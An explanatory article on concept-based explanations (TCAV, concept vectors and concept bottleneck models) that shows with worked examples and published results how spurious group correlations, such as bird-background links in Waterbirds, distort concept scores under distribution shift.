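# Spurious group correlations in concept-based explanations under distribution shift

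## Concepts, groups and distribution shift

A concept-based explanation uses familiar words to describe what a machine-learning model's predictions depend on. A concept is a human-named property of an input, such as "striped", "has a beard" or "bone spur". Older methods mostly work with pixels. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of a photograph to which the output is most sensitive, but the viewer has to work out what those parts have in common. With concepts, an auditor can ask directly how much a prediction of "zebra" depends on stripes.

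Concept-based explanations are computed from data, and in any dataset some properties occur together. If nearly all the bearded faces in a dataset belong to men, a score for "has a beard" may partly measure the influence of being a man. The score may then change when the proportion of men changes, even though the model is the same. A change in the proportion of men is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model or explanation (the source) and the data to which it is later applied (the target).

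*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes methods that look for concepts in a trained model, such as concept vectors, from models that have concepts built in, such as concept bottleneck models.

### Concept vectors and TCAV

A neural network turns an input into a series of lists of numbers, one list per layer, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. A concept vector is a direction in that space used to represent a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as the "concept activation vector", or CAV.

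Suppose a network sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and an analyst wants to know whether a hooked bill makes the network more likely to predict "waterbird". She collects a set of photographs of birds with hooked bills and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to the probe's flat decision boundary and points towards the hooked-bill side.

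If the probe works well, the concept is decodable: the information is there in the activations. The network may still make no use of it, so Kim and colleagues added a second step, Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Take one waterbird photograph x, with activations f(x). Move those activations a tiny distance along the concept vector v and see whether the network's raw score h for "waterbird" goes up. The rate at which it rises or falls is a directional derivative:

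S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which the derivative S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 waterbird photographs, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a small positive value counts as much as a large one.

Any two sets of photographs yield a vector, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random photographs and keep the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. This catches meaningless vectors but is much less useful against a consistent error. If the birds with hooked bills nearly all have sea behind them, all 500 vectors can lean towards water. When Kim and colleagues ranked images of stripes by similarity to "CEO", pinstripes came first, which shows how much a vector can pick up from its pictures.

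The paper also tests TCAV in a case where the right answer is approximately known. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption matched the picture. Each network's accuracy on caption-free images showed approximately whether it depended on the caption or the picture, and the TCAV scores followed this closely. Fifty people who judged the same question from saliency maps picked the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. I would put some weight on this result, but the caption examples were unusually clean because the researchers had shuffled all the other pixels, and photographs from a search engine don't isolate a concept in this way.

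### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g turns a photograph x into predicted concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and f turns those concepts into a species. Training needs examples with both concept labels and final labels. Their bird data have 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. A second task uses ten clinical features to grade arthritis in knee X-rays.

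The restriction slightly reduced accuracy on birds, where the best version had a species error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays.

In return, a person can correct the model between its two stages. If the first stage has predicted a black wing and the bird's wing is brown, she overwrites that value and the second stage recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true concept labels. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 3. But corrections made predictions slightly worse in one model, whose training had put too much weight on the final label, so that its concept units matched their intended concepts less closely.

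Overwriting a concept's value also directly measures reliance, the degree to which changing the concept changes the model's prediction. Reliance describes the model and need not match causation in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. A model could predict arthritis well by relying on swelling, even though reducing a patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

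All this assumes that the first stage predicts the right concepts, which one would normally check on held-out data. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the held-out data are skewed.

### Birds on land and on water

The standard case of such a skew comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto forest or open water, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training data had water behind them and 95% of landbirds had land. They called the result Waterbirds. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024) gives the training counts:

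| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

A group is a part of the data defined by an attribute, often combined with the label. Here the attribute is the background and the label is the type of bird, which makes four groups, one per inner cell.

The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in these data but is not causal and need not hold elsewhere. Classifying the training photographs by background alone, with "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, gives the correct label for 4,555 of 4,795, or 95%. In the test photographs, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each type of bird on each background, so the same rule is correct for exactly half of them.

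The two sets differ in their mixture of groups, which is called subpopulation shift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the source as a weighted sum of groups, Σ α_g P_g, and the target as Σ β_g P_g. P_g, the distribution of inputs in group g, is the same in both, and only the weights differ. *Mind the GAP* (2024) adds that, in practice, the target weights are unknown at training time.

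Average accuracy depends on those weights, unlike worst-group accuracy, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) defines as the lowest accuracy across pre-defined subgroups. The table shows an example using the group accuracies of a concept-based model in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), measured on 1,000 test images. The paper's four groups are assumed to follow the customary order, which very nearly reproduces its average of 84.7%. The last column is hypothetical and swaps the two backgrounds' shares within each type of bird.

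| Group | Accuracy | Share in training mix | Share in test mix | Share in reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.6% | 73.0% | 38.9% | 3.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.5% | 3.8% | 38.9% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 77.0% | 1.2% | 11.1% | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 98.2% | 22.0% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Average accuracy | | 96.5% | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |

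For the training mix, the weighted average is (3,498 × 97.6 + 184 × 70.5 + 56 × 77.0 + 1,057 × 98.2) / 4,795 = 96.5. The model and its accuracy on each group are the same in all three columns, but the average drops by 23 points from the first column to the last.

Sagawa and colleagues found a larger gap in an ordinarily trained network, with accuracy of 97.3% on average, weighted by the training proportions, and 60.0% on the worst group. The network had classified every training photograph correctly, including waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. Recent runs of ordinary training do better. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 74.9% on the worst group, although this falls to 33.4% when the two rare groups are missing from training. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the strength of the correlation.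 In *Attention IoU* (2025), it fell from 81% to 21% as the share of birds on their matching background rose from 50% to 100%, and heatmaps showed the network's sensitivity shifting from the bird to the background.

Methods designed for this problem have closed much of the gap on Waterbirds. In a comparison in *SAGE* (2026), several of them reach close to 90% accuracy on the worst group, most using group labels. Waterbirds images are artificial composites, but the same pattern appears in ordinary photographs. Sagawa and colleagues counted 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training pictures of celebrities. A network trained on these pictures to recognise blond hair reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group.

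The definition of subpopulation shift is idealised, since the data within real groups also changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within a rare group of Waterbirds, and most of the methods it compared lost considerable worst-group accuracy.

### The data, the model and the explanation

The data, the model and the explanation can each change under a shift. The TCAV formula shows that an explanation depends on data as well as on the model, although it looks like a statement about the model alone. The network supplies f and h, and the analyst's photographs of hooked and other bills supply v. She then counts positive derivatives over a further set, the waterbird photographs, to get the share. The audit set is the concept-labelled data on which someone computes an explanation, and a different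 audit set can give a different score for the same network.

Suppose, for example, that the derivative for "hooked bill" is positive for 90% of waterbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land. The TCAV score is 0.87 over the training photographs, of which 1,057 show water and 56 show land, and 0.65 over the test photographs, which are evenly split. The network and the concept vector are the same in both calculations. An analyst who saw only the two scores might well conclude that the second score came from a network that relied less on bills. If someone had also retrained the network between the two calculations, the analyst could not tell from the scores how much of the drop came from the retraining and how much from the change in photographs.

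In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation is part of the model, so the weights that map concepts to labels don't change unless someone retrains it. However, the part that predicts concepts from the image can still make mistakes on unfamiliar backgrounds. The explanation "waterbird, because of the hooked bill" may then correctly describe how the model reached its answer even though the bird doesn't have a hooked bill.

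Researchers differ over which of these problems matters most. One view is that concepts withstand a shift. A bird's bill is hooked whatever the background, so a model that predicts from such properties should hold up better, as Koh and colleagues found when they changed the backgrounds in their bird images. Another view is that a concept score depends on the audit set as much as on the model, so the score may change for reasons unrelated to the model. A third is that explanations have to include groups explicitly. This view also applies to shift explanations, which are mappings that describe how source data would have to change to resemble target data. These mappings can fail to match a group in the source with the same group in the target, a fault known as group irregularity.

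These views are emphases within a research literature rather than organised camps, and the author lists overlap. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang worked on both Waterbirds and concept bottleneck models, and Been Kim worked on both TCAV and concept bottleneck models. "Concept Bottleneck Models" also qualifies the first view, stating that an arbitrary set of concepts should not be expected to make a model more robust.

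## How a group gets into a concept score

The three views differ on the practical consequences, but the arithmetic by which a group affects a concept score is compatible with all of them. A very simple model of a network's activations can show this arithmetic. The example and its numbers are invented.

Take the network that sorts waterbirds from landbirds. Let c be 1 if a photograph shows a hooked bill and 0 if it doesn't, and let g be 1 if the background is water and 0 if it is land. The activations at one layer are

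activations = c·u + g·v + noise

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. (The letter v stood for the concept vector in the TCAV formula. Here it is the direction for water.) A hooked bill moves the activations one unit along u, and water moves them one unit along v. The noise averages zero and has nothing to do with bills or backgrounds.

Suppose the network's raw score for "waterbird" is the position of the activations along v. This network relies only on water. Swapping a straight bill for a hooked one would not change its output, so its reliance on hooked bills is zero.

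### One model, three audit sets

The simplest way to get a concept vector is to take the average activations of the photographs with hooked bills and subtract the average of those without. This is the difference of means. The first average is u plus v times the share of hooked-bill photographs that show water, P(g=1 given c=1). The second is v times the corresponding share among the other photographs, P(g=1 given c=0). Subtracting gives the concept vector w:

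w = u + d·v, where d = P(g=1 given c=1) − P(g=1 given c=0)

The network's score rises at rate 1 along v and doesn't change along u, so its derivative along w is d for every photograph. This derivative is supposed to be the score for hooked bills, but it equals the difference in how often the two sets of photographs show water.

| Audit set | Water among hooked bills | Water among other bills | Concept vector | Derivative | TCAV score |
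|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | u + 0.8v | 0.8 | 100% |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | u | 0 | decided by sampling noise |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | u − 0.6v | −0.6 | 0% |

The network is the same in all three rows. Yet an analyst with the first audit set would conclude that hooked bills push every photograph towards "waterbird", and an analyst with the third would conclude that they push every photograph away from it. With reasonably large audit sets, both findings would pass the significance test of Kim and colleagues. They also scale the vector to length one, which changes 0.8 to 0.62 but doesn't change the sign, so the TCAV score stays the same.

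For a network that relies only on hooked bills, the derivative along w is 1 in all three audit sets. More generally, if the network's score rises at rate a along u and rate b along v, the derivative is a + b·d. The audit set therefore affects the derivative only to the extent that the network uses the group, which supports the first view. But a network that uses both hooked bills and the group can get a badly wrong score. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the derivative in the third audit set is −0.1 and the TCAV score is 0%, although hooked bills raise this network's output.

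Random comparison photographs, which TCAV normally uses, don't help. If they come from the same population and a fraction r of them show hooked bills, the vector becomes (1 − r)(u + d·v), which is shorter but points in the same direction.

### The balanced audit set

All photographs share one derivative in this example, so the TCAV score can only be 0% or 100%. For the second audit set, the true derivative is exactly zero, which counts as "not positive" and gives a score of 0%. In a finite sample, the shares of water are never perfectly equal and the noise never quite cancels, so the estimated vector has a small v term of random sign. The score is then 0% or 100%, with equal probability.

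More photographs make the v term smaller but don't make its sign more predictable, so the score is still as random as a coin flip. If the noise has variance 0.25 in every direction and each set has n photographs, the standard deviation of the v term is 1/√n, which falls from 0.1 with 100 photographs to 0.01 with 10,000.

The same thing happens in real networks. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. They confirmed this on images, tables and text. But the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to inputs whose derivative is close to zero. They recommend averaging the score over several runs with a modest N.

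In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) prefer to estimate one vector from all the examples and replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, so that a derivative near zero counts as roughly one half. The vote's steepness is adjustable, and at the setting they consider most principled, the score is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the data. Under their model, a truly neutral concept is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. This is less misleading than a coin flip, but one run in ten would still give 0.9 or more.

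Repeated runs can also mislead when only the comparison photographs change between runs. Suppose the analyst has 50 photographs of hooked bills from a balanced source, and 27 of them show water. A split at least this uneven would occur about two times in three. She keeps these 50 and draws 50 fresh comparison photographs for each run. Even if the noise in her own 50 cancels out, the v term averages 0.04 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is positive in about 66% of runs. Over 500 runs, that is far enough from 50% to pass the significance test easily, but the test has only detected that her sample has four more photographs with water than without.

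Neither averaging nor gradual votes help with the first and third audit sets, where the v term has a mean of 0.8 or −0.6 at any sample size.

### Difference of means or a classifier?

The original TCAV method trains a classifier instead of subtracting averages, and this does reduce the contamination. The easiest classifier to analyse is the linear discriminant, which takes the difference of means and divides it by the variance within each set. (In full, it multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix, but the two directions are uncorrelated here.)

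In the first audit set, with the noise variance still at 0.25, the means differ by 1 along u, so the weight is 1/0.25 = 4. Along v the means differ by 0.8. The variance there is 0.34, because each set mixes two backgrounds in proportions 0.9 and 0.1, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the noise variance. The weight is therefore 0.8/0.34, or about 2.35. The probe's vector has 0.59 units of v for each unit of u, compared with 0.8 for the difference of means. The derivative is still positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score is still 100%.

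How much the classifier helps depends on the noise. With a noise variance of 0.01 the ratio drops to 0.08, and with a variance of 1 it is 0.73. The background adds little evidence when the concept is easy to read directly, and more when it is hard to read. If every hooked bill has water behind it and no other bill does, the classifier doesn't help at all, and both methods return equal parts of u and v.

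The contaminated probe is also more accurate on new photographs with the same mixture, half of them with hooked bills. The discriminant is right 89% of the time, while a probe that used only u would be right 84% of the time. The discriminant's accuracy drops to 78% only when the backgrounds are balanced. Skewed held-out data can therefore make a probe look better than it is, as they can with a concept bottleneck model. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) make the same point with real images in *Probing the Probes*. Probes trained without any example of the concept reached 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

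All this seems to favour classifiers over the difference of means, but Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue the reverse in *Navigating Neural Space*. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions, and compared each image's activations with and without the concept to obtain the concept's true direction. The difference of means was closer to this direction at every layer they tested, although the classifier separated the two sets better.

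The two results are compatible because the disturbances differ. Pahde and colleagues study "distractors", signals unrelated to the concept label. A distractor is equally common in both sets, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, but a classifier's vector tilts to reduce the variance the distractor adds. In the example, suppose the photograph's brightness shifts the activations by the same random amount along u and v, with variance 0.25, and the audit set is balanced. The difference of means is still u, but the discriminant becomes proportional to u − v/3. With that discriminant, the network that relies only on water gets a TCAV score of 0%, although hooked bills have no effect on it and d is zero.

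The difference of means is the better choice when the disturbances are unrelated to the concept. When a group is correlated with the concept, a classifier may be less wrong, but neither method is reliable. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Computing the vector within groups

A more direct remedy is to hold the group fixed. Using only the photographs with water, the analyst subtracts the average without hooked bills from the average with them. Both averages contain a full unit of v, so it cancels and leaves u. The same subtraction on the photographs with land also gives u, because neither average contains v. Averaging the two vectors therefore gives u whatever the proportions in the audit set. For the network that relies only on water, the derivative is then zero, apart from sampling error. Reporting that derivative with its uncertainty is better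 than converting it into a TCAV score, which would again be determined by chance.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the same reason for a similar rule. They want a vector for the confounder, such as a watermark, so they hold the class fixed instead. They write that if the examples came from several classes, the vector would follow "a superposition of confounding and causal concepts". *No Training Wheels* (2025) also computes its "bias direction" from groups with the same class but different values of the confounder.

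Every picture in the audit set needs a group label as well as a concept label, and Delzer and Bender note that group labels are rarely available in practice. The analyst must also identify the group in advance. Holding the background fixed does not control for the photographer, the season or the size of the bird, any of which may correlate with hooked bills. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that imbalances can remain even in an explicitly balanced dataset.

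The averaging also requires examples in every cell. With 100 photographs of hooked bills and 100 of other bills in the proportions of the first audit set, the four cells hold 90, 10, 10 and 90. Most of the sampling error comes from the two small cells, and the averaged vector is only as precise as one from 72 photographs spread evenly over the cells. If one cell is empty, the analyst can still use the background that has both kinds of bill and assume that the result applies to the other background. If hooked bills occur only on water and other bills only on land, no calculation on these data can separate u from v, and she has to find or make new pictures.

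Another remedy is to penalize vectors of different concepts that are not perpendicular to each other. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) observe that concepts such as "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in pictures of men, get similar vectors when each is fitted separately. In the first audit set, if half the photographs have hooked bills, the difference-of-means vectors for "hooked bill" and "water" have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, even though u and v are perpendicular. Their penalty separated the concept vectors almost completely while largely preserving the vectors' ability to detect their concepts.

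This method doesn't need examples in every cell. But perpendicularity alone can't identify the right pair, because rotating u and v together by any angle gives another perpendicular pair. In the example, the perpendicular pair nearest to the two contaminated vectors is u and v only because hooked bills and water are equally common. The method also assumes that the network represents the two features in perpendicular directions.

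### Where the linear model breaks down

That assumption is likely to be the first to fail in a real network. If u and v overlap, with u·v = 0.3, the derivatives for the three audit sets become 1.1, 0.3 and −0.3. Computing the vector within groups removes d and leaves 0.3. This remainder shouldn't be removed, because it is a real effect. A hooked bill now moves the activations partly in the direction of water, so adding one to a picture does raise the network's output.

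A network may also represent a concept differently in different groups. Suppose a hooked bill strengthens the signal for water by 0.5, but only in photographs that contain water. The concept vector is then u + 0.5v when computed within the water photographs and still u within the land photographs. The derivatives are 0.5 and 0, and each is correct for its own group. Their average is 0.25 with equal weights, or 0.45 if the analyst weights the groups by their share of hooked bills in the first audit set. The second average again depends on the proportions in the audit set. Reporting the two derivatives separately is more informative than averaging them.

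In the example, the network's score is also a linear function of the activations, so every photograph has the same derivative and the TCAV score jumps between 0% and 100%. In a real network, the layers above the one under study usually make the derivative vary between photographs. A change in d then flips the derivative's sign for only some photographs, and the TCAV score changes by a smaller amount that no simple formula predicts.

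Finally, a concept may not correspond to a single direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied vectors that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. Across 36 datasets, steering worked more reliably where the activation differences of individual training examples pointed the same way, and Braun concludes that the vectors are unreliable when one direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Researchers can make a similar check with concept vectors computed within groups. If the vectors from water and land point in clearly different directions, by more than sampling error would explain, a single score for "hooked bill" averages two different things.

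## The case that concepts withstand a shift

The main argument for concepts is that many species share them. Many bird species have hooked bills, for example. If a species always appears against the same background in training, a network can predict the species from the background. A concept shared by many species appears against all of their backgrounds, so it should be less closely tied to any one of them.

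Suppose half the birds in a training set are waterbirds, and that 95% of waterbirds but only 5% of landbirds have water behind them, a gap of 90 percentage points. Suppose also that 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds have hooked bills. Water is then behind 77% of the birds with hooked bills (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) and 23% of the others, so the gap for the concept is only 54 points. In general, the concept's gap is the label's gap multiplied by the difference in the share of waterbirds between birds with and without the concept, which is 0.6 here. This difference can't be more than 1, so the concept is never more closely tied to the background than the label is.

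However, this only works if the background depends on the label alone. In the celebrity pictures, the label is blond hair and the group is sex. Beards are much more closely tied to sex than blond hair is, so a model that had to predict "has a beard" first could depend more on sex than one that predicted hair colour directly. Koh and colleagues similarly expect a bottleneck to help when artefacts of the training data correlate more strongly with the label than with the concepts.

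### Experiments with changed backgrounds

The best-known evidence for this view is a 2020 experiment by Koh and colleagues, using a dataset they called TravelingBirds. In the training pictures, they gave each of 200 bird species its own type of place, so black-billed cuckoos, for example, all appeared on forest paths. They then shuffled the places in the test pictures, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops.

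The table compares the results with those of models trained and tested on the original photographs. Of the three bottlenecks, the joint model learns both stages together, the sequential model learns the second stage from the first stage's predictions, and the independent model learns the second stage from the true concept labels.

| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
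|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

On TravelingBirds the bottlenecks do clearly better than the ordinary network, as the sharing argument predicts. But they still misidentify nearly half the birds. Their concept error also roughly doubles, from about four wrong attributes out of 112 per bird on the original photographs to about eight.

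Small drops in concept accuracy can affect many inputs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to check sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. At a lower image resolution, each concept detector was only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

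The concept labels in TravelingBirds also limit what the experiment can show. Koh and colleagues assigned them by species, so if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". In the training pictures, the background identifies the species and the species determines all 112 labels, so a network could in principle predict every concept perfectly from the background. This is harder to learn when species share a concept, but still possible. For a concept found in 40 species, the network would have to recognise 40 categories of background instead of a single feature of the bird. The argument depends on that feature being easier to learn than the backgrounds, which might not hold for a different dataset or network.

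A later experiment showed a smaller advantage. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, put birds on plain coloured backgrounds, with a randomly chosen colour for each species. The colour matched the species in 80% of the training pictures and 30% of the shifted test pictures. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 86.9% on test pictures like the training set to 27.7% on the shifted ones, close to what it would get from the colour alone. The independent bottleneck fell from 81.1% to 30.9%. Its three-point lead is about as large as the uncertainty the paper reports for each figure. The best model reached 36.2%. It used two additional loss terms, one to predict the species alongside the concepts and one to keep the internal representations of concepts apart.

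Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also trained models to tell men from women in celebrity pictures where blond hair was correlated with being a woman. When they changed this correlation, the ordinary network reached 76.3% accuracy, the independent bottleneck 76.2%, the sequential bottleneck 76.1% and the joint bottleneck 80.1%. The lack of a gain for the independent and sequential bottlenecks is not surprising, because with only two labels, few classes can share a concept. The joint model's gain is harder to attribute to the concepts, because joint training lets information about the label into the predicted concepts. If the gain came from restricting the model to concepts, the stricter independent and sequential models should have gained at least as much.

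The three basic bottlenecks also showed little sign of being more robust in general than the ordinary network. Across seven kinds of image corruption, such as blur, snow and fog, they classified between 61.8% and 63.4% of the birds correctly on average, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary network.

### Swapping one attribute of a bird

Both experiments changed the background but left each species with its usual attributes. A model could do well by recognising a blue jay from its general appearance and reporting the attributes that blue jays usually have. Testing whether a model recognises the attributes themselves requires a bird with an attribute that its species lacks, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

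In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) made 38,400 such pictures. Their image generator starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tended to produce a normal blue jay. They therefore generated two pictures together from the same starting noise, one of the yellow-crowned blue jay and one of a bird that the generator could easily draw with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the generator's noise predictions for the two pictures wherever these were similar, which carried the yellow crown over to the blue jay. They then averaged the predictions less in later steps and discarded the second picture at the end.

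Bader and colleagues used only the 33 species for which a separate classifier recognised all 20 trial pictures. They generated 500 pictures for each pairing of species and new attribute, used a vision-language model (a model trained on both images and text) to check whether the attribute was present, and kept the 50 most confident cases. People then checked 40 pictures per attribute for the new attribute and for unwanted changes to the bird. After this, 768 pairings remained. According to the human checks, the attribute labels were 98.9% accurate. In the original bird photographs, the labels for individual pictures matched the species-level labels only 57.5% of the time on the attributes compared.

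The table gives the accuracy of four models and of human annotators. The last column, added here, averages the two columns before it. Answering "absent" every time, or tossing a coin, would give 50% in that column.

| | All attributes, original photographs | New attribute detected | Old attribute no longer reported | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
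| Joint bottleneck | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| Separate network per concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% |
| Human annotators | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

The independent and joint bottlenecks score almost perfectly on the original photographs, but when an attribute is replaced, they miss the new one more than half the time. About half the time they also report the old one. This would be expected if the concept predictor largely infers attributes from the species, and so depends on the group, which here is the species.

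The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single one, has the highest detection rate of any bottleneck tested, at 45.7%. Bader and colleagues point out that this is below chance, but the comparison is a little harsh because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a good detector will favour "absent" and miss some that are present. Across both columns, the model does better than chance, though much worse than people.

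The last of the four models almost never reports the attributes in the swap test, yet its concept accuracy on the original photographs is 79.4%. High concept accuracy can therefore mean little, and the concept embedding model's 81.3% is less impressive than it looks.

Bader and colleagues also trained bottlenecks on the labels of individual photographs, because species-level labels teach a model to give every blue jay the same answers. The detection rate fell further, to 32.8% for the independent model and 27.1% for the joint one, which suggests that species-level labels are not the only cause of the low rate. The photograph labels are noisy, and real blue jays still have blue crowns, so the training data gave the models little reason to learn the crown separately.

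Another possible objection is that the pictures are artificial. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the separate classifier made no errors on the chosen species, although that tested the recognition of species, not concepts. Running the bottlenecks on generated birds with nothing swapped would be a better control.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) also provide evidence from real photographs. They blacked out parts of birds and measured how much the predicted concepts changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a concept's predicted value changed by an average of 0.113 when they hid the part it describes and 0.107 when they hid an unrelated part. In one example, the model predicted the colour of a completely hidden tail.

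Raman and colleagues found that training on a larger share of the concept combinations in their datasets made predictions for the same concept value vary less from picture to picture. This gives the sharing argument some support, because it suggests that concepts become more reliable when they actually occur in many combinations. But a dataset of real birds contains only the combinations found in nature.

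### Leakage

Even a concept that the model predicts correctly can carry information about the label or the group, which is called leakage. This is possible because the first stage of a bottleneck usually passes on a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no.

Suppose the first stage gives every hooked bill a value of 0.95 when the background is water and 0.75 when it is land. Both values round to "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect. But the second stage can use 0.85 as its threshold for predicting "waterbird", and it then classifies hooked-billed birds by their background. The explanation still attributes the prediction to the bill. When the backgrounds change, the label predictions fail even though every reported concept is right.

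This differs from the blue jay's crown, where the reported concept is wrong. Raman and colleagues make a similar distinction between leakage and a predictor's use of irrelevant parts of the input. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the example, because the second stage could no longer distinguish 0.95 from 0.75, but it would not correct the crown error. Rounded values can still carry information about the group when there are many of them, since 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to identify a species.

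Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou used rounding to test for leakage. They tested a version of their new model without the term that separates concepts. Its accuracy on ordinary bird photographs fell from 83.6% to 83.0% with rounding at test time, and to 82.1% with rounding during training. They conclude that the model doesn't depend on leaked information. The result supports their conclusion for these photographs, but the second stage could still use the little information that leaks through in a way that fails when the backgrounds change.

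Skirzyński and colleagues found a much larger effect in models whose concept labels came from an automated system. Replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones should help, but it lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6% in a bottleneck with machine-labelled concepts. The machine labels might have differed from the correct ones, so the researchers also tried rounding the model's own predictions to yes or no, which would turn the 0.75 in the example above into 1. Rounding changed none of the model's yes-or-no answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have been using information in the exact values. The same drop appeared on two real datasets.

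Leakage therefore also affects how well a person can correct a model. Some bottlenecks pass on extra numbers with each concept, partly to make up for concepts missing from the list. If a correction changes only the stated concept, the extra numbers still come from the unfamiliar picture and may cause errors in the second stage. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) studies such corrections under distribution shift.

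### Adapting the bottleneck after deployment

If a fixed bottleneck fails on new data, one response is to keep adjusting it. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, propose a method called CONDA, which uses unlabelled pictures from the target. It works on bottlenecks built from concept vectors in a large pretrained network. Choi and colleagues state plainly that concept-based predictions are not inherently more robust, and they distinguish three ways in which such a bottleneck can fail, with a remedy for each:

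- If noise or blur disturbs the concept scores, CONDA adjusts the concept vectors so that the scores for each class look as they did in the source.
- If the concepts have changed their relation to the label, it refits the weights that map concepts to labels.
- If the list of concepts is incomplete, it adds new concept vectors and tries to name them afterwards.

The target images have no labels, so CONDA generates provisional ones. It runs two predictors that use the pretrained network without a bottleneck and takes the more confident prediction as the label.

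On Waterbirds, one unadapted bottleneck had an accuracy of 97.8% in the source and 32.0% in the target, averaged over the two classes. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model was probably relying on backgrounds that had mostly switched. A direct classifier on the same network did better in the target, with 54.1%, so here the concepts made the model less robust. CONDA raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 60.7%. (The paper also reports "worst-group accuracy", but this is the accuracy on the worse of the two classes and not on the worst of the four groups.)

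None of the concepts in the unadapted bottleneck described birds. It had learned to predict "landbird" from land and "waterbird" from water, so deleting those concepts would have left it with little to base a prediction on. CONDA improved the bottleneck by adding five concepts, three of which Choi and colleagues identified as feathers, wings and beak. But the refitted weights also made land evidence for "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as a successful adaptation to the new correlations. That description is accurate, but the model has partly exchanged one spurious correlation for its opposite and would probably fail again if the backgrounds switched back.

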